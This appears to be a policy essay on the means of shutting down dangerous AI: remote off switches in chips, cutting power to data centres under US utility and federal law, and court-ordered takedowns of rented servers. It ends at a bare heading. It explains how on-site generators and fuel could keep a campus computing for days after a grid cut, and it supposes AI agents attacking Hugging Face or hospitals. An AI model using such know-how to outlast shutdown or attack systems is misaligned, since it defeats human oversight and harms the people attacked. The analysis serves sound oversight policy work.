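The commercial objection to putting an off switch in AI chips is that buyers would stop trusting the chips and turn to other suppliers, so the switch would reach less of the market. Nobody sells an AI chip with a known off switch, so there is no direct test of this. But owners of tractors, trains, fighter jets, solar equipment and buses have learned, or come to suspect, that someone else could stop their machines remotely, and many of them complained but kept buying.

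### Switches that protect the owner

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. According to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, they hauled some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya but couldn't use them because someone had locked them remotely. Farm Equipment (2022) names the dealer as Agrotek and credits Agrotek, not Deere, with disabling the machines. The evidence is thin because CNN relied on one Ukrainian businessman, and DW pointed out that CNN didn't name him.

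If the story is true, the lock did what its owner wanted. Farmers complain about a different use of Deere's software. Deere spent years blocking independent repairs and threatening repair shops with legal action, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026).

The Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC also seem to want the same thing from a switch. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that both companies had ways to disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post ran the story as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, and the Bangkok Post's version adds that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. China has not invaded, so the switch remains untested. TSMC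 has little reason to object to it, because it would lose its machines only after losing control of its factories. It also couldn't easily change suppliers, because no other company sells machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light.

### The Polish trains

The case of Newag, a Polish train manufacturer, is the best test of how buyers react when a switch seems to work against them. Its Impuls trains kept breaking down after independent workshops serviced them. One workshop, SPS, couldn't find the fault, and the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie charged it penalties that reached 2 million zloty (about €462,000). The operator decided that SPS lacked the skill for modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an extra fee and found that they worked, according to Notes from Poland.

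SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' controllers and decompiled it. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) describes the conditions they found that would lock a train. Some trains locked after standing still for 21 days, and others locked when GPS placed them at independent workshops. One train locked itself on November 21 and December 21 each year and recovered on the first of the following month. The November date matched maintenance that an independent workshop had planned for 2021. Poland's computer emergency response team judged the analysis trustworthy.

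Newag denies programming any locks. Newag (2025) blames the anomalies on hackers who interfered with the trains' control systems without permission. But as Woźniak points out, the company stated in its copyright lawsuit that Dragon Sector had not installed any modified software. This makes it hard to believe that the researchers created the locks.

Dragon Sector got several trains running again by changing values in the controllers' memory. It didn't fix the train with the date-based lock, because that would have meant altering the software and certifying it again. Newag argues that changing a stored value isn't a repair and that the researchers therefore had no legal ground to decompile its code. The EU's highest court ruled in the *Top System* case that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly.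 If a vendor had disclosed an off switch, a court might not treat it as an error, but a European chip buyer who wanted to remove a hidden one would probably cite this ruling.

Poland's competition authority opened an inquiry into the Newag affair. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* describes an audit, begun in March 2024, of a contract for 17 Newag trains. Newag has sued SPS and Dragon Sector's members in two courts for more than 11 million zloty, according to Spider's Web.

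Yet Newag's revenue rose from 1.23 billion zloty in 2023, when the findings became public, to 2.39 billion in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Newag S.A. (WSE:NWG)* (2026). New orders are better evidence of trust than revenue, because a train company delivers for years on old orders. Parkiet's *Akcje Newagu mocno w górę. Wyniki zaskoczyły rynek* (2026) lists several from the first half of 2026, including seven trains ordered by the region of Małopolska and its railway for about 311 million zloty, and four more ordered by Silesia for about 157 million. Newag now has deliveries under contract until the end of 2029, according to Puls Biznesu's *Wiceszef Newagu* (2026).

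Public buyers had more than two years to consider the evidence and still bought Newag's trains, perhaps because they needed new ones and had few other manufacturers to choose from. Newag might have grown even faster without the scandal.

### Jets, inverters and buses

Buyers can also lose trust in a vendor without proof that an off switch exists. In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office in charge of the program replied, “There is no kill switch,” in a statement reported by Breaking Defense (2025). Belgium's chief of defense said he had no indication that a remote shutdown was possible.

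These denials may well be true, but they didn't address the allies' main worry, which was whether they could trust the American government. The Belgian general himself said that the F-35 program relied on spare parts circulating between countries. The War Zone's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the United States could cripple an ally's jets by withholding support. Gizmodo notes that neither Canada's prime minister, who was reviewing his country's order, nor Portugal's defense minister, who had voiced similar doubts, mentioned a kill switch.

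The evidence about Chinese solar inverters, which convert solar panels' output into current the grid can use, is weaker. In May 2025 Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some inverters. One of them said that experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The sources gave few details and didn't say how many products the experts had examined, as pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* points out. An undocumented radio could give someone a way to shut down an inverter, but its presence doesn't prove that anyone planned to. Utilities already knew that inverters allow remote access for maintenance, and they typically install firewalls to block direct contact with China, according to the Reuters report in TechCentral.

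Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a new Chinese Yutong bus and a three-year-old Dutch VDL bus in a disused mine, where no outside signal could interfere. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls through a Romanian SIM card, which the company used for software updates and diagnostics. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates this way.

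Yutong replied that nobody could control steering, braking or acceleration remotely, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). This doesn't contradict Ruter, whose concern was the power supply. Some newspapers went much further than Ruter, including a German outlet that claimed the tests had shown China could remotely control 850 buses in Norway, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025). The Danish transport company Movia later cited Norwegian advisers who had found that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, according to an AP report in Newsday. Whether "control" here includes stopping the bus is unclear.

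Ruter had more than 100 Yutong buses, and the measures it announced didn't include getting rid of them. It could keep them because it had found a way to control their outside connection itself. Ruter found that the bus's critical systems had only one such connection, which made the bus easy to isolate. It began building firewalls and a way to delay updates so that its staff could inspect them first, and it planned stricter security requirements for future purchases.

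### Nvidia in China

Nvidia lost much more business in China, although nobody has shown that its chips contain a switch. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator asked whether the location tracking American lawmakers wanted could give the United States access to secure systems, and Nvidia firmly denied it, according to TRT World.

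Nvidia's reported sales of its H20 chip fell about 99 percent, from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

The summons can't explain the whole drop. Washington had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed to allow them again only in July. China had also been promoting domestic chips for years, so accusing Nvidia of hiding a backdoor suited its industrial policy whether or not officials believed the accusation. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the stronger H200, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

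Chinese technology companies might have kept buying the H20 if the choice had been theirs alone, but their government had different interests and could discourage them from buying. Nvidia's sales abroad therefore depend partly on whether governments trust the United States, and a better-designed chip can have only a limited effect on that trust.

### From lost trust to lost reach

These cases support the claim that a switch lowers trust only when buyers think someone might use it against them. TSMC has no obvious reason to fear ASML's switch, but F-35 buyers had doubts about the jet even though it apparently has no switch. An off switch in Nvidia's chips would probably worry a Chinese or Gulf buyer much more than an American one. Nvidia's past denials would also no longer reassure buyers, because they would know the switch was real.

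The weakest step in the argument is the next one, from distrust to lost customers. Newag's customers placed new orders, and Ruter kept its buses. Buyers leave when they have an acceptable alternative, or when their government wants them to use a worse one. American developers have neither reason. If Congress required off switches in every AI chip that American companies sell or rent out, including Google's and Amazon's, OpenAI would have to turn to Chinese chips to avoid them, and it would have little reason to trust those more.

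Even if many buyers left, the switch could still cover much of the market. Suppose a chipmaker has 80 percent of new sales and puts an off switch in every new chip. If computing capacity grows tenfold in two years, new chips will by then provide at least nine-tenths of it. The switch would reach about 72 percent of all capacity if every customer stayed, and about 54 percent if a quarter of the chipmaker's customers left at the start.

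But that 54 percent might be the wrong part of the market. Customers who expect to be cut off have the strongest reason to leave, and they may include the governments and developers the switch was meant for. If they left, the chipmaker would also lose its current power to withhold the next generation of chips from them. Lost trust is therefore quite a strong argument against a switch meant to restrain China, but a much weaker one against a switch that covers only data centers in the United States.

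### Attackers and shared control

Attackers can also target an off switch. In Norway, experts found security flaws in a Chinese software update platform that listed Yutong among its customers. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but an attacker who had found them first might have been able to interfere with many vehicles at once. Nvidia makes a similar point about single points of failure in its chips. A switch can also do damage without an attacker. The Polish train with the date-based lock kept stopping for about three weeks a year, long after the 2021 maintenance that the lock seems to have targeted.

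One reply is to divide control of the switch. The buyer, the chipmaker and a regulator could each hold a digital key, with any two keys needed to stop the chips. If each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance of a thief getting at least two keys is about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent if a single key controlled the switch.

Dividing control this way need not make a justified halt less likely. If each of the three keyholders has an 80 percent chance of approving one in time, at least two will do so about 90 percent of the time. But if the buyer is running the dangerous system and refuses to approve, the chipmaker and the regulator must both do so, and the chance falls to 64 percent.

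Shared keys can't fix a flaw in the chip that lets an attacker bypass them all. They also might not reassure a foreign buyer. If the chipmaker and the regulator are both American, they can shut down the buyer's chips without its consent. Giving the buyer a veto would solve that problem, but it would also let a reckless buyer keep its AI running.

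## Cutting the electricity

Every accelerator needs electricity, regardless of who made it or what its owner wants, so cutting the power avoids most of the problems with an off switch built into the chip. A utility can disconnect a data center within minutes of deciding to. But large data centers have batteries and generators to keep them running when the power is cut, and an American utility may normally refuse power only for reasons related to payment, safety or the grid.

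### Who can open the switch

A small data center takes power from the local distribution network, as a factory or hospital does. A campus built for frontier AI usually connects to high-voltage transmission lines through a substation, and several parties can cut off its power.

| Who | What they can do | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Local utility | Open the breakers on its lines to the site | Unpaid bills, unsafe equipment, theft of power, grid emergency |
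| Transmission owner | Open the breakers at the high-voltage substation | Faults, maintenance, grid emergency |
| Grid operator | Instruct the companies that own the wires to cut load | Shortage or instability on the grid |
| Landlord | Open the breakers inside the building | Breach of the lease, fire or electrical danger |

A court or government agency can also order any of them to cut the power, if it has the legal authority. The landlord's breakers can be the most effective because some sit between the batteries and the servers. Everyone else cuts power upstream of the batteries, which disconnects the site from the grid but may leave every chip running.

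PJM Interconnection runs the largest American grid, serving 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It told Reuters that it has no authority to curtail power to individual sites and would have to rely on utilities and state governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. To disconnect one data center in Virginia, an official would need to go through the utility, Dominion Energy.

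### The duty to serve

Most American utilities have a monopoly over the wires in their territory. In return, they have a duty to serve, which means supplying anyone there who pays and follows the technical rules. Virginia law, for example, requires utilities to provide reasonably adequate service to any person or company along their lines that wants it. The duty protects unpopular businesses, whether newspapers or AI developers, from a monopoly that could otherwise ruin them by refusing them power.

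Texas's general disconnection rules have narrow exceptions that let a utility cut a customer off without warning if it knows of a dangerous condition, or if somebody has tampered with its equipment or is stealing power. A lawyer could argue that an AI attacking hospitals is a dangerous condition. But in a rule about wires and meters, the phrase more naturally means a hazard from the electricity itself, such as a fire risk or a live cable. A utility would have to be bold to apply the rule to software that is harming someone in another state.

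Special tariffs for very large customers don't fill this gap. A tariff is a utility's published prices and terms, which a regulator approves. AEP Ohio's data-center tariff, which Ohio's regulators approved in July 2025, applies to new data centers above 25 MW. It makes them pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. These terms protect other customers from paying for power lines that a data center never fully uses. They don't address what its computers are doing.

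### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further than most states in preparing to cut off data centers, but only for when the grid is short of power. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025, directs the Public Utility Commission to set connection standards for new or expanded sites above 75 MW, or above a lower threshold if the commission finds one necessary.

The law requires these large customers to disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand but can't export power to the grid. In an emergency, once the grid operator ERCOT has used almost all the services it can buy on the market, it may have the utility order a customer with such generators either to run them or to cut consumption. A data center can obey this order without turning off any computers by starting its generators.

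A separate provision on forced cuts requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, and to install “any necessary equipment or technology” before connecting them. It has no 75 MW minimum, though it exempts some critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. The provision doesn't mention remote control, although some descriptions of the law call it a remote-disconnection requirement. A breaker that the utility can open from its control room would be the obvious way to comply.

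The provision applies during "firm load shed," when there isn't enough power for everyone and a utility cuts off customers who are entitled to it. Even then, the utility must consult the customer where feasible. So Texas utilities would probably be able to physically disconnect most new AI campuses, but this law wouldn't entitle them to do so in response to something an AI had done.

The law also creates a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays customers of at least 75 MW to cut their demand in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. If a large new customer wants to draw power directly from an existing power plant, the commission may require it to reduce consumption during certain events. Neither measure helps much against an AI attack, since the first is voluntary and the second depends on conditions set in advance to protect the grid.

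The commission has spent much of 2026 turning the law into rules, and much of the argument has been about money. Its March draft included a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Boldt (2026), in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. A 1 GW campus would have paid $50 million. The commission dropped the fee in September and extended projects' deadlines for starting up, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. It had already approved “ride-through” rules in July, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*. Such rules require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, because regulators currently worry more about data centers leaving the grid suddenly than about being unable to remove them.

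### PJM's attempt to do the same

PJM has found it much harder to get similar powers. Texas runs most of its grid largely outside federal regulation, so its legislature could decide the matter. PJM's rules need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), while its member states keep authority over sales to final customers.

In a letter of January 16, 2026, PJM (2026) set out its board's plan for new large customers that don't bring their own new generation. PJM would connect them but curtail their power before turning to emergency demand response, in which other customers cut their use. PJM's *Board Directed ‘Connect and Manage’ Problem / Opportunity Statement* (2026) says the plan is meant to protect households from outages. The detailed proposal PJM filed in August covered new sites of at least 50 MW that hadn't secured their own supply by June 2027.

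FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). If FERC won't let a grid operator single out data centers to prevent blackouts, an operator that singled out one data center because of its software would have a much weaker case.

PJM filed a new plan on November 16. It includes a registry of sites of at least 50 MW and new types of transmission service. Some of these are "non-firm," meaning the customer accepts limits on its grid power under certain conditions. PJM asked for the new services to begin on March 16, 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026). Other grid operators filed plans at about the same time, and some focused on flexible demand and rules for customers who bring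 their own capacity (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

FERC had told PJM to create the non-firm services. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (National Law Review, 2026) says they are for customers “willing and able” to limit what they take from the grid. Data center operators are most likely to be willing if they have their own power, because they can then keep computing when the grid supply stops. Cutting off grid power may therefore have the least effect at the sites where it is legally easiest.

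### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Secretary stronger powers than PJM has. In an electricity emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power, the secretary can order the “generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy” that he thinks will best meet it. Secretaries have traditionally used this authority to keep power plants running. In 2026 Secretary Chris Wright also applied it to data centers' generators.

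The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists at least 13 orders on backup generation issued by mid-November, four of which the department later extended. The first, on January 24, let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites during a winter storm. The orders covered Texas, PJM, Duke Energy's territory and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central states.

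The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) let PJM direct large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort, just before or during forced blackouts. It exempted generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers and water plants. The department issued the order on July 3, during a heat wave. The evening before, conditions had nearly forced PJM to use the same authority under an earlier order.

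It is less clear how often grid operators have used these orders. Tom's Hardware reports that PJM curtailed data centers under an order in May, but the department's list records only that it authorized PJM to do so. In July the department still described tens of gigawatts of backup generation as largely untapped. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) points out that the January orders put reliability ahead of air pollution rules and could expose nearby communities to dangerous diesel fumes from the generators.

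These orders move a data center onto its own power so that it, and any AI it hosts, can keep running while the grid serves others. The secretary would also struggle to use section 202(c) to shut down an AI, because the section deals with electricity emergencies and authorizes orders to produce and deliver power.

If an AI attacked the grid itself, the president could declare a grid security emergency under a separate part of the Federal Power Act, section 215A, which covers malicious electronic attacks. The Energy Secretary could then order emergency measures to protect the grid, which might include cutting off the attacker's data center. An attack on hospitals or on a software company like Hugging Face probably wouldn't count as a grid security emergency unless it also threatened the power system.

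### When a gigawatt disappears

A grid operator must keep generation and consumption almost equal at every moment. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, generators briefly produce more power than customers use. Their turbines speed up, which raises the frequency of the current above its normal 60 Hz. Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines.

Northern Virginia's data centers showed this by accident on July 10, 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester on a 230 kV line failed. The line's automatic controls kept trying to reconnect it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between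 25 and 40 percent of normal.

The data centers then disconnected from the grid automatically, without any utility cutting them off. Many had controls that counted voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until someone manually switched it back. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers.

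Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal. Operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, equipment that raises voltage when the lines are heavily loaded. Nothing serious happened, but NERC warned that the risk would increase as data centers grew.

On July 22, 2026, a single 230 kV line in Northern Virginia failed. Protection equipment correctly disconnected it, but about 3,800 MW of data center load still dropped off the grid. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published on PJM's news site, describes two waves. The loss of the first 2,970 MW raised voltage so much that another 1,099 MW switched to backup power. PJM cut generation and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, well under the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

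PJM's early account said that the event had no significant effect on reliability. By November, when it wanted approval for stricter rules, it was describing serious threats to the safety of the grid. Both can be true, since operators can handle a dangerous event well, but PJM had an obvious reason to stress the danger. Power Magazine explains that the event could have been worse if generators had already been running at their minimum output, because they couldn't have reduced it further to help bring frequency down.

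These events suggest that a large grid could manage a deliberate cut to one campus. If the frequency change is roughly proportional to the lost load, the 2024 figures imply that suddenly dropping a 1 GW campus would raise frequency by about 0.03 Hz. Local voltage would be a greater concern than frequency. The same cut would have a larger effect in Texas, whose separate grid is much smaller. Cutting several neighboring campuses at once could set off a second wave like the one in 2026.

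A utility could avoid most of this danger by disconnecting the campus in stages:

1. It tells the grid operator which lines it will open and when.
2. The grid operator arranges for generators to reduce output and prepares to switch off capacitor banks.
3. The utility removes about 100 MW at a time, waiting two minutes between blocks so that voltage can settle.
4. It keeps the breakers open until everyone agrees on a similarly gradual return, because a sudden reconnection can be as disruptive as a sudden loss.

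Removing 1 GW this way would take about 20 minutes. NERC has recommended that agreements with large customers limit how fast those customers connect and reconnect. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), PJM's November proposal would require computing sites of at least 50 MW to stay connected through brief disturbances, but PJM is still working on limits to how fast those sites can change their demand.

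So grid safety is a good reason to call the grid operator before cutting off a campus, but not to leave the campus connected. A 20-minute delay would hardly matter against an attack that takes days.

### A campus with its own power

The larger problem is that a data center with backup power can keep running after the cut. A campus that uses 1 GW, including cooling, might have batteries for a few minutes, enough diesel to run everything for 48 hours, and gas turbines that can supply half its load.

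In 48 hours, the campus uses 48 million kWh. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kWh, so running the whole campus on diesel for that long would take about 13 million liters. But the turbines supply half the power, so the generators burn fuel at half that rate and the fuel lasts 96 hours.

| Time after the grid cut | Power source | Computing still running |
|---|---|---|
| First few minutes | Batteries, while the generators start | All of it |
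| Up to 96 hours | Turbines and diesel | All of it |
| After 96 hours | Turbines | Half, as long as gas arrives |

OpenAI's agents needed five days to break into Hugging Face. If they had been running on this campus and the utility had disconnected it at the start, they would still have had full power for four days and half power on the fifth.

The developer could make its supply last much longer by shutting down less important work. If the dangerous system and its cooling needed only 100 MW, the turbines could power them for as long as they had gas. Even without the turbines, the diesel would last 20 days. The developer could also refill the tanks, but at full load on diesel alone, the campus would burn 270,000 liters an hour, the contents of about nine large tanker trucks.

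An outsider who wanted to cut all power to the campus would therefore have to stop the electricity, the gas and the fuel deliveries, then wait for the fuel stored on site to run out. Each comes from a different supplier with its own contracts and legal duties. Somebody could instead open the breakers inside the building, but that requires help from the people at the site, who could then cut the power without the utility.

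The example may overstate the campus's ability to keep running. The grid helps turbines hold a steady frequency, so they can't always keep running when they are disconnected from it. AI computing makes the frequency harder to hold when thousands of accelerators start and stop work together. A company may also buy less diesel backup for a training site than for a public service, since it can restart a training run from a saved copy. If so, a power cut would be much more effective against training than against a chatbot.

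### Who has backup now

The best evidence that such backup works comes from the Virginia disturbances. In July 2026, data centers using about 3,800 MW, equal to more than a third of the roughly 10 GW that PJM supplies to large computing sites, moved to on-site power with almost no warning. In 2024, much of the load stayed on backup for hours. These events show that taking a data center off the grid often doesn't turn it off, though they don't show how many sites could last 48 hours.

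AI campuses also have larger power plants. In July 2025 the county health department in Memphis permitted 15 gas turbines, totaling 247 MW, at xAI's Colossus site, where Anthropic now rents computing. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe planned a gas plant of about 360 MW for a site of about 1.2 GW. If the Abilene plant could run without the grid, it could supply about 30 percent of the campus's power. That is a smaller share than in the example, but more than enough to run one dangerous system.

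More sites will probably add their own generation, though how much depends partly on rules regulators are still deciding. PJM forecasts up to 30 GW of additional large computing load by 2030, and its board wants to connect customers sooner if they bring new power plants. An on-site plant might keep a campus running after the utility disconnected it, but a plant elsewhere on the grid wouldn't. Texas lets customers with enough backup power use it instead of cutting consumption. These policies are sensible ways to prevent blackouts, but they are also making data centers harder to shut down from outside.

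### What a utility knows and risks

A utility knows even less than a cloud provider about what a data center is running, because an agent attacking hospitals uses power like any other program. PJM's proposed registry would record each large site's location and power use, but not which developer's models run there. A utility serving a rented data center might know only who the landlord is.

A utility that cut the power would also lose revenue, about $1.4 million a day for a 1 GW campus at an illustrative price of $60 per MWh. The customer's losses could be many times larger. Utility tariffs commonly limit liability for outages, but a utility would find it hard to defend a deliberate cut without legal grounds as an ordinary outage.

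A utility would be in a much safer position if a court or an authorized agency ordered the cut. The utility could then supply the breakers and engineers and leave the court or agency to decide whether the AI was dangerous. It still couldn't stop the data center's own generators or reach copies of the model at the developer's other sites.

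## Court-ordered private takedowns

Private companies already get court orders to shut down computers they don't own. The best-known example is Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers and investigators that has filed around 40 cases since 2008, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026). In a typical case, Microsoft sues criminals it can't name and asks a judge to order other companies to cut off the criminals' servers. A hospital could try the same method against an AI attacking it from rented machines, but would have to move much faster than Microsoft usually does.

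### From evidence to injunction

In June 2026 Microsoft sued the people behind Amadey and StealC in a federal court in Miami. Amadey gets criminals into a victim's computer, and StealC steals the passwords on it. The dates below come from the list of court papers in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026).

1. The unit gathers evidence that the criminals are harming Microsoft itself, since a company can't sue only on the public's behalf. Attacks on its customers, misuse of its trademarks and the cost of investigating all help.
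2. On June 10 Microsoft filed a sealed complaint against five unnamed "John Does." Sealing kept them from learning about the case and moving their servers.
3. On June 11 the judge issued a temporary restraining order without hearing from the defendants. The judge also let Microsoft start demanding information at once, which can help it identify them.
4. The order directed registries and registrars, the companies that manage and sell internet domain names, to transfer the criminals' domains to Microsoft or disable them. Infected computers often use these names to find the servers that control them. In other cases, courts have also ordered hosting companies to disable the servers themselves.
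5. On June 24 Microsoft published the case online. The court accepted this as formal notice to the defendants, who had 21 days to answer.
6. On July 7 the judge issued a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

Microsoft had its first court order within a day and announced the takedown two weeks after filing. It moved against more than 200 domains and internet addresses. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) credits domain registrations and notices to service providers as well as the court order. The takedown also needed police help outside the United States, where Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks malicious networks, worked with foreign law enforcement to seize StealC domains, according to its *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026).

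### The legal grounds

An earlier order sets out the usual legal grounds. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia restrained two people accused of running a phishing scheme, which tricks victims with fake emails. Microsoft relied on:

- the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans breaking into computers and lets a victim sue, usually if it lost at least $5,000 in a year
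- the Lanham Act, the main American trademark law, because criminals often use Microsoft's name to fool its customers
- older claims for interfering with property, taking it, or profiting unfairly from it
- the All Writs Act, a law dating from 1789 that lets federal courts issue orders they need to make their other orders work

In the Amadey and StealC case, Microsoft also used RICO, a law against organized crime, to treat the separate developers of the two tools as members of one conspiracy.

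The All Writs Act matters most for cloud providers, because the host of a criminal's server usually hasn't broken any law. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a judge could use the act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The company had done nothing wrong, but the Court found that its help was necessary, that it was closely enough connected to the matter, and that helping would not burden it much. A cloud provider could easily meet the first two conditions, but it could dispute the burden if the order would cost it tens of millions of dollars a day in fees.

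The exact wording of an order matters too. In 2020 a court ordered hosting companies to disable servers that controlled a network of infected computers called TrickBot. The order in *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), against a network of more than ten million infected devices called BadBox 2.0, was weaker. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed Google to serve its injunction on hosts, "requesting" that they make their best efforts to disable servers and suspend service. Many hosts would comply, but a request might not be enough for some. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, for example, lets it suspend service only if an injunction expressly requires suspension.

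### Results and recoveries

The unit's recent cases have mostly targeted businesses that sell tools to other criminals.

| Case | Announced | What the criminals sold | What the unit and its partners took offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaccoonO365 | September 2025 | Kits for stealing Microsoft passwords | 338 websites |
| RedVDS | January 2026 | Cheap virtual computers | Two domains and the main web server |
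| Tycoon 2FA | March 2026 | Phishing kits that get past two-step logins | 330 domains |
| Fox Tempest | May 2026 | Digital signatures that make malware look legitimate | A website, hundreds of virtual machines and about 1,000 accounts |
| Amadey and StealC | June 2026 | Tools for breaking in and stealing passwords | More than 200 domains and internet addresses |

The case against RedVDS was the unit's first major civil action outside the United States. The unit went to a British court as well as one in Florida because a British company hosted the service, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. Euronews' *European schools and businesses hit as Microsoft disrupts global cybercrime subscription service* (2026) reports that German authorities moved to seize the main server. Shutting down this fairly small business therefore took authorities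 in three countries.

In the Fox Tempest case, Microsoft filed on May 5, got its order three days later and announced the takedown on May 19. Cloudzy, a foreign host that Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* (2026) places in Dubai, helped disable the virtual machines. Microsoft had first tried to stop the group without a court, by revoking more than 200 of its certificates in October 2025. The judge cited that attempt's failure as a reason to intervene, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026).

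The case closest to AI involved a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members used stolen customer keys to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, made thousands of harmful images and sold access to others. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on December 19, 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. The following February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them, who live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft needed a court order to reach the group's website, though it could cancel stolen keys to its own service without one. The group misused an AI, but people were in charge throughout.

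These numbers measure what Microsoft took offline, not how much crime it prevented. Operators often try to come back. Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another signing service, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, violated the court's first injunction, and Microsoft needed a second in July 2024, according to its law firm, Cahill (2024). Even so, Microsoft says the first action cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent.

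Some cases have ended better for the unit. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the operators of the ZeroAccess network gave up after the unit and European police kept tracing their new servers. Investigators made arrests in Nigeria three months after the RaccoonO365 takedown. In several long cases, a court-appointed monitor has let the unit take down new domains without starting over. One such arrangement, against a Russian state hacking group, lasted until March 2025, more than eight years after the case began.

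### No-IP and TrickBot

The unit made its worst mistake in 2014. No-IP, an American company, gave people internet names for home computers whose numerical addresses kept changing. Criminals used some of these names to control malware. Microsoft obtained a secret court order and took over 23 of No-IP's domains, planning to block the criminals and let everyone else through.

The plan failed, and lawful users lost service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the attempt to stop a network of 18,000 infected machines disrupted nearly five million innocent subdomains. No-IP said it first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on June 30, when its chief executive received the court order at home, according to Krebs on Security (2014). The company said it normally responded to abuse reports within 24 hours. If that's true, Microsoft could have asked first, waited a day,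 and spared millions of people an outage. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later settled with the company.

The TrickBot takedown of October 2020 had the opposite problem, because the target recovered. TrickBot was a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021) describes a court order that covered data centers and hosting providers in six states. The judge expected the operators to move, so the order also let Microsoft send these companies new addresses to block without another hearing. The operators brought up replacement servers anyway, some beyond the reach of American courts, and TrickBot was spreading again the next year. Microsoft still achieved one of its aims, which was to disrupt TrickBot shortly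 before the American presidential election.

### An AI on rented servers

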